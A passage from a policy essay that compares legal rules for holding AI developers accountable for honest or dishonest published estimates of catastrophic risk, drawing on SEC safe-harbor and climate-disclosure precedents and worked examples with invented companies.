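A good record on small forecasts might not carry over to catastrophes. Calder could be honest about its filters and lie only about the largest risk. It could also pick easy questions, since a company that gives a 1% chance to 100 nearly impossible events will get an almost perfect score. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the questions. The record would then help show whether Calder's assessors are any good, but a court would still need another way to tell whether the company reported their views honestly.

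### Punishing only false facts

The narrowest rule would punish only false embedded facts, which are the checkable claims about the past or present that an estimate states or implies. A court could check whether Calder had reported its assessors' views and test results accurately without deciding what the true chance was. Securities law already works much like this in practice, as the suits against Cruise and Tesla showed.

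A company can get around such a rule by leaving out the facts. *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* (Ervine, 2026) quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn's advice that companies introduce their risk factors as beliefs and opinions about the future, with past events mentioned only as examples. SpaceX put a similar disclaimer in its IPO filing. Ervine also describes a company that warned that losing any of its ten largest clients would hurt its revenue. Investors complained that it hadn't disclosed that some clients were considering leaving. The Sixth Circuit sided with the company, reasoning that such a warning shouldn't lead a reasonable investor to infer "anything about the present." If Calder published a bare "1%" under a disclaimer like Gibson Dunn's, there might be no factual claim to check.

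A legislature could respond by listing facts that every published risk estimate implies, regardless of any disclaimer. The list might include that the speaker believes the estimate and that it falls within the range of the company's internal estimates. This list is hypothetical, for comparison, but *Omnicare* already treats a speaker's sincerity as a fact. However, investors would again have to prove what an executive believed, an expensive question that a rule about facts was supposed to avoid.

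### Good faith and a reasonable basis

A broader test protects an estimate that the speaker believed and had good grounds for. The SEC's Rule 175 and SB 53's exception already use this test in different forms. In 2022, the SEC proposed using it again in a rule that would have made companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. Companies would have had to rely heavily on other people's data, so the proposal protected these figures unless someone showed that the company lacked a reasonable basis or good faith. The SEC dropped this protection when it dropped the reporting requirement (Lynn 2024, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rules*).

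This test can catch a careless developer as well as a dishonest one, but judges would have no accepted method to compare Calder's work with. After a disaster, almost any check that Calder skipped will look like one it should have run. A company might then be safest copying its competitors' estimates, even if its own researchers have good reasons to disagree.

Besides checking whether Calder followed its own safety framework, judges could ask whether it consulted the people who knew most and recorded their objections. They wouldn't have to treat industry custom as the standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but that was no defense, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. The paper is about negligence, but the same reasoning could apply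 to risk estimates. If a cheap experiment would have shown that Calder's model behaves much worse when it doesn't recognize a test, the company could lack a reasonable basis for its estimate even though no competitor had run the experiment.

The remaining objection is that an honest developer might spend years in costly litigation, because judges could rarely end a case early. The SEC's 1979 rules had the same problem.

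### The safe harbor in the SEC's climate rule

In March 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to require listed companies to disclose how climate change could affect their business. Many of these disclosures would have depended on contested assumptions about the distant future, and the SEC gave some of them a safe harbor. According to the text in Free Writings' *Regulation S-K Subpart 1500* (2024), it covered:

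- transition plans, which set out how a company will reduce its climate risks
- scenario analysis, which explores how the company would fare in several possible futures
- the carbon price a company uses in its own planning
- climate targets and goals.

The rule treated all of this information as forward-looking except historical facts, such as the money a company had spent on its plan. The SEC excluded these facts because they don't involve "assumptions, judgments, and predictions about future events" (quoted in Lynn 2024, another post in the same series). The safe harbor also covered IPOs and companies that didn't yet report to the SEC, both of which the 1995 statute excludes.

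A safe harbor for AI risk estimates could use the same structure. The SEC could declare that a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is a forward-looking statement, but that test results and incident counts are not. This would settle whether the 1995 definition covers such estimates. A developer could then publish its estimate in an IPO filing without strict liability for an honest error.

But this structure wouldn't solve the problem of dishonest estimates. The climate rule applied the PSLRA's safe harbor without changing its conditions, including the "or" between them. In some courts, good warnings might therefore have protected a company that announced a climate target it knew it would miss. Lynn thought the new safe harbor added little, because the PSLRA arguably covered most of these plans already, but that it did provide clarity and protection in IPOs.

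No court ever applied the climate safe harbor. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in the Eighth Circuit, and stopped defending it in March 2025. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), published in May, the SEC proposed to withdraw the whole rule, arguing that it had exceeded its authority and that the rule's costs outweighed its benefits. The court had paused the case without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and that the SEC was still reviewing them on August 31. It doesn't seem to have made a final decision by early December. So there is no evidence on whether the safe harbor would have made climate forecasts more candid.

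The SEC objected to forcing companies to disclose climate information. Its power to extend the safe harbor comes from a different provision, in the PSLRA, and protecting voluntary estimates wouldn't require any disclosure. The agency could therefore abandon the climate rule and still protect AI risk estimates. A&O Shearman quotes SEC Chairman Paul Atkins's aim for securities litigation: to "shield the innovator from the frivolous—and protect the investor from the fraudulent." That aim doesn't specify how a judge should tell the two apart.

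Mandatory estimates also face a constitutional problem. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that required companies to report their climate-related financial risks. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), the court held that the law compelled noncommercial speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. The court let California keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. A law that made Calder publish its incident count might survive for similar reasons, while one that made it publish a probability of catastrophe would be more vulnerable. A safe harbor for voluntary estimates should be easier to defend, because no company would have to publish one.

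### A safe harbor that companies have to earn

The PSLRA's safe harbor can protect a company that tells investors very little about how likely a danger is. A stricter version could protect only companies that publish enough for others to examine the estimate. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal of this kind for AI risk, so the following version is a construction, assembled partly from SEC rules. To qualify, Calder would have to publish:

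- the lowest, median and highest estimates of its assessors, for a stated period and amount of harm
- the method they used and the tests they relied on
- the main assumptions, such as which safeguards would stay on
- the strongest evidence against the estimate, including internal dissent.

In return, investors couldn't sue over the estimate unless they proved that Calder knew it was false or misleading. The PSLRA protects a forward-looking statement if it carries meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove such knowledge. This version would require both, so warnings wouldn't protect a known lie. Calder would remain liable under ordinary law for any false fact in the supporting material.

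The SEC's market-risk rule is the closest precedent. According to the Federal Register (1997), the agency adopted it together with a safe harbor for the information it required. Companies that report a value at risk must describe their model, its assumptions, and any important limits that keep the figure from showing their full exposure. If a change to the model has a material effect, the company must explain why it made the change and give comparable figures. A similar requirement would be valuable for AI risk, because otherwise a developer could lower its estimate by quietly changing its definition of a catastrophe.

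The obvious way to abuse an earned safe harbor is to publish a range so wide that it can't be wrong. Calder could announce that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.001% and 50%. But this would bring Calder bad publicity, since newspapers would report that it couldn't rule out a 50% chance. Calder would also have to publish its assessors' real estimates. If nobody at Calder had estimated more than 4%, the upper end of the range would be a false statement of fact.

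A harder problem is that Calder chooses which contrary evidence to include. It could list six weak objections and leave out the one that worries its researchers. Calder would lose its protection if investors could show that it knowingly left that objection out, but they would probably need a leak to learn of the omission. Some evidence would also help attackers, so Calder would sometimes have a legitimate reason to withhold it.

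### A duty to correct

An estimate that was honest when published can become misleading as new evidence arrives. Suppose that in March Calder publishes a median estimate of 1% for the probability that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, with a range of 0.2% to 3%. In May it gets a test result that is four times as likely if the model will contribute to one as if it won't. The result raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 3.9%. The new estimate is outside the published range, but the PSLRA's safe harbor imposes no duty to update the old one.

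A rule could require Calder to publish a correction whenever its median estimate leaves the published range or one of its stated assumptions stops being true. This trigger is also hypothetical, but parts of it appear in published proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption fails.

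A legislature could copy the deadline in the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, which gives listed companies four business days to report a material incident on Form 8-K. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose adding AI incidents to the form. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks filed from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, rather than risks. Their examples of incidents include major outages and errors that affect many customers. A rise in a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk wouldn't clearly count, because they want companies to report effects on the business instead of "abstract capabilities."

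If developers must publish bad news when they find new evidence of it, they have a reason not to look. Kierans and colleagues cite research that described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. The law could counter this by making developers repeat their main tests on a fixed schedule, though it can't specify tests that nobody has invented yet.

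Developers would also fear that investors would treat a correction as an admission of dishonesty. Congress addressed a similar fear in its 1998 act on Year 2000 disclosures by limiting their use as evidence against the companies that made them. A legislature could likewise bar investors from using a prompt correction to prove that the earlier estimate was dishonest. Investors could still use internal documents to show that Calder had known about the problem for months.

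### Confidential reports to a regulator

Confidential reporting would avoid the bad publicity that discourages companies from publishing numbers. SB 53 already lets large developers report some risk assessments to California confidentially. Under a broader design, which is again hypothetical, a developer would send a regulator all its assessors' estimates and the supporting evidence before publishing a summary.

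The regulator could then compare the public and private versions without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. If Calder's public summary gave a median of 1% and its confidential report gave 4%, the regulator would have nearly all the evidence it needed. It could also receive details of safeguards that would be dangerous to publish.

But everyone else would have to trust the regulator. Investors might keep reading that the risk is "low" while the regulator holds an estimate of 10% and does nothing. The regulator could publish combined figures, such as a range of 0.1% to 6% for developers' median estimates, but with so few developers, readers might easily guess which company gave which estimate.

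A dishonest company could also send the regulator false estimates. This would be harder if each assessor had to submit her own figure directly, because the chief executive would need to persuade several people to lie instead of editing a summary. If the regulator were a federal agency, lying to it could be a crime.

### Outside review as a condition of protection

A law could also protect an estimate only if independent experts have examined the work behind it. Published proposals for AI safe harbors often involve outside review, but they don't protect risk estimates. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. Consumer protection law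 would still apply, so a developer could still be held liable for lying to the public about its risks.

Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors for auditors and for researchers who study AI safety in good faith. None of these proposals would protect a developer's own risk estimate, but a legislature could offer that protection as an additional reward for accepting review.

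Vale's worthless stability certificates show how outside review can fail. The company under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and it controls what the reviewer sees. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. As of January 2026, they thought the top two levels weren't yet feasible. A determined liar might therefore pass a review and gain legal protection from it.

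The climate rule required reviewers of a company's emissions figures to be independent experts. If a reviewer resigned or the company dismissed it, the company had to disclose this and describe any disagreements between them, even ones they had settled. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for Calder to replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors.

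The SEC also dealt with reviewers' fear of being sued. Free Writings shows that under the climate rule, a company could use some emissions reviews in a registration statement without exposing the reviewer to Section 11 liability as an expert. A small nonprofit might agree to review Calder's safety claims if it had the same protection.

A reviewer can check whether Calder ran the tests it described and whether the published range matches the assessors' records. Protection from liability should depend on checks like these, not on whether the reviewer endorses the estimate. A reviewer can't confirm that the chance of catastrophe is 1% any better than Calder can, so its endorsement of that number would give investors false confidence.

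### Three developers under each rule

Suppose three invented developers each release a model in March:

- **Ashby** is candid and wrong. It publishes a median estimate of 1% and a range of 0.2% to 3%, along with its methods and the main objections. In October, criminals use its model in an attack that kills 60 people. Investigators conclude that the danger was much greater than Ashby's careful assessors had thought.
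- **Merrow** is vague. It writes, "We believe the risk is low." Its executives believe this, but its assessors have never written down a number.
- **Thorne** is dishonest. It reports that its assessors' median estimate is 1% and their highest is 3%. Their real median is 20%, which its chief executive accepts. No catastrophe occurs.

The table assumes that a regulator can sue even if no investor has lost money.

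| Rule | Ashby | Merrow | Thorne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the outcome | Punished | Not punished | Not punished |
| Punish only false facts | Not punished | Not punished; there is little to check | Punished if the real estimates come out; a bare "1%" might have escaped |
| Good faith and a reasonable basis | Not punished, but perhaps only after a long case | Not punished if it had good grounds for "low" | Punished if the real estimates come out |
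| Earned safe harbor | Protected | No special protection | Loses protection if the real estimates come out |
| Duty to correct | Not punished if it reported new evidence promptly | Unclear when "low" would need correcting | In breach from the first day, if the real estimates come out |
| Confidential reports | Not punished | Has to give the regulator numbers; the public may still read only "low" | Has to lie to the regulator too, or gets caught |
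| Outside review | Keeps its protection | Has to explain "low" to a reviewer to gain protection | Caught if the reviewer sees the assessors' records |

Judging by the outcome gives the wrong result for both Ashby and Thorne. The other rules all spare Ashby from liability, but they differ in how much it must spend to prove its honesty.

Merrow does well under any rule that only punishes false statements. Confidential reporting makes it produce numbers. The earned safe harbor gives it a reason to be more specific, but won't change what it publishes if Merrow is content without extra protection.

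Thorne's liability depends almost entirely on whether someone sees its internal estimates. If nobody does, the liability rules won't matter much. Confidential reports and outside review are therefore useful mainly because they reveal such documents. A legislature could combine either one with a good-faith test or an earned safe harbor.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose Thorne gains $50 million by lying, and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching the lie. The penalty has to exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable on average. But if there is also a 3% chance that a court wrongly punishes an honest developer such as Ashby, a $250 million penalty costs that developer an expected $7.5 million, and it may publish nothing as a result.

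In general, if the penalty is just large enough to deter the lie, the expected cost to an honest developer is

*gain from lying × (chance of punishing an honest developer ÷ chance of catching a liar)*

Now suppose confidential reports and outside review raise the chance of catching Thorne to 60%, while the chance of wrongly punishing Ashby stays at 3%. A penalty of about $83 million would be enough to deter the lie, and Ashby's expected cost would fall to $2.5 million. These figures are invented and leave out legal fees and the cost of the reviews, but they show why a legislature that wants to protect honest developers should try to catch more liars before it raises the penalty.
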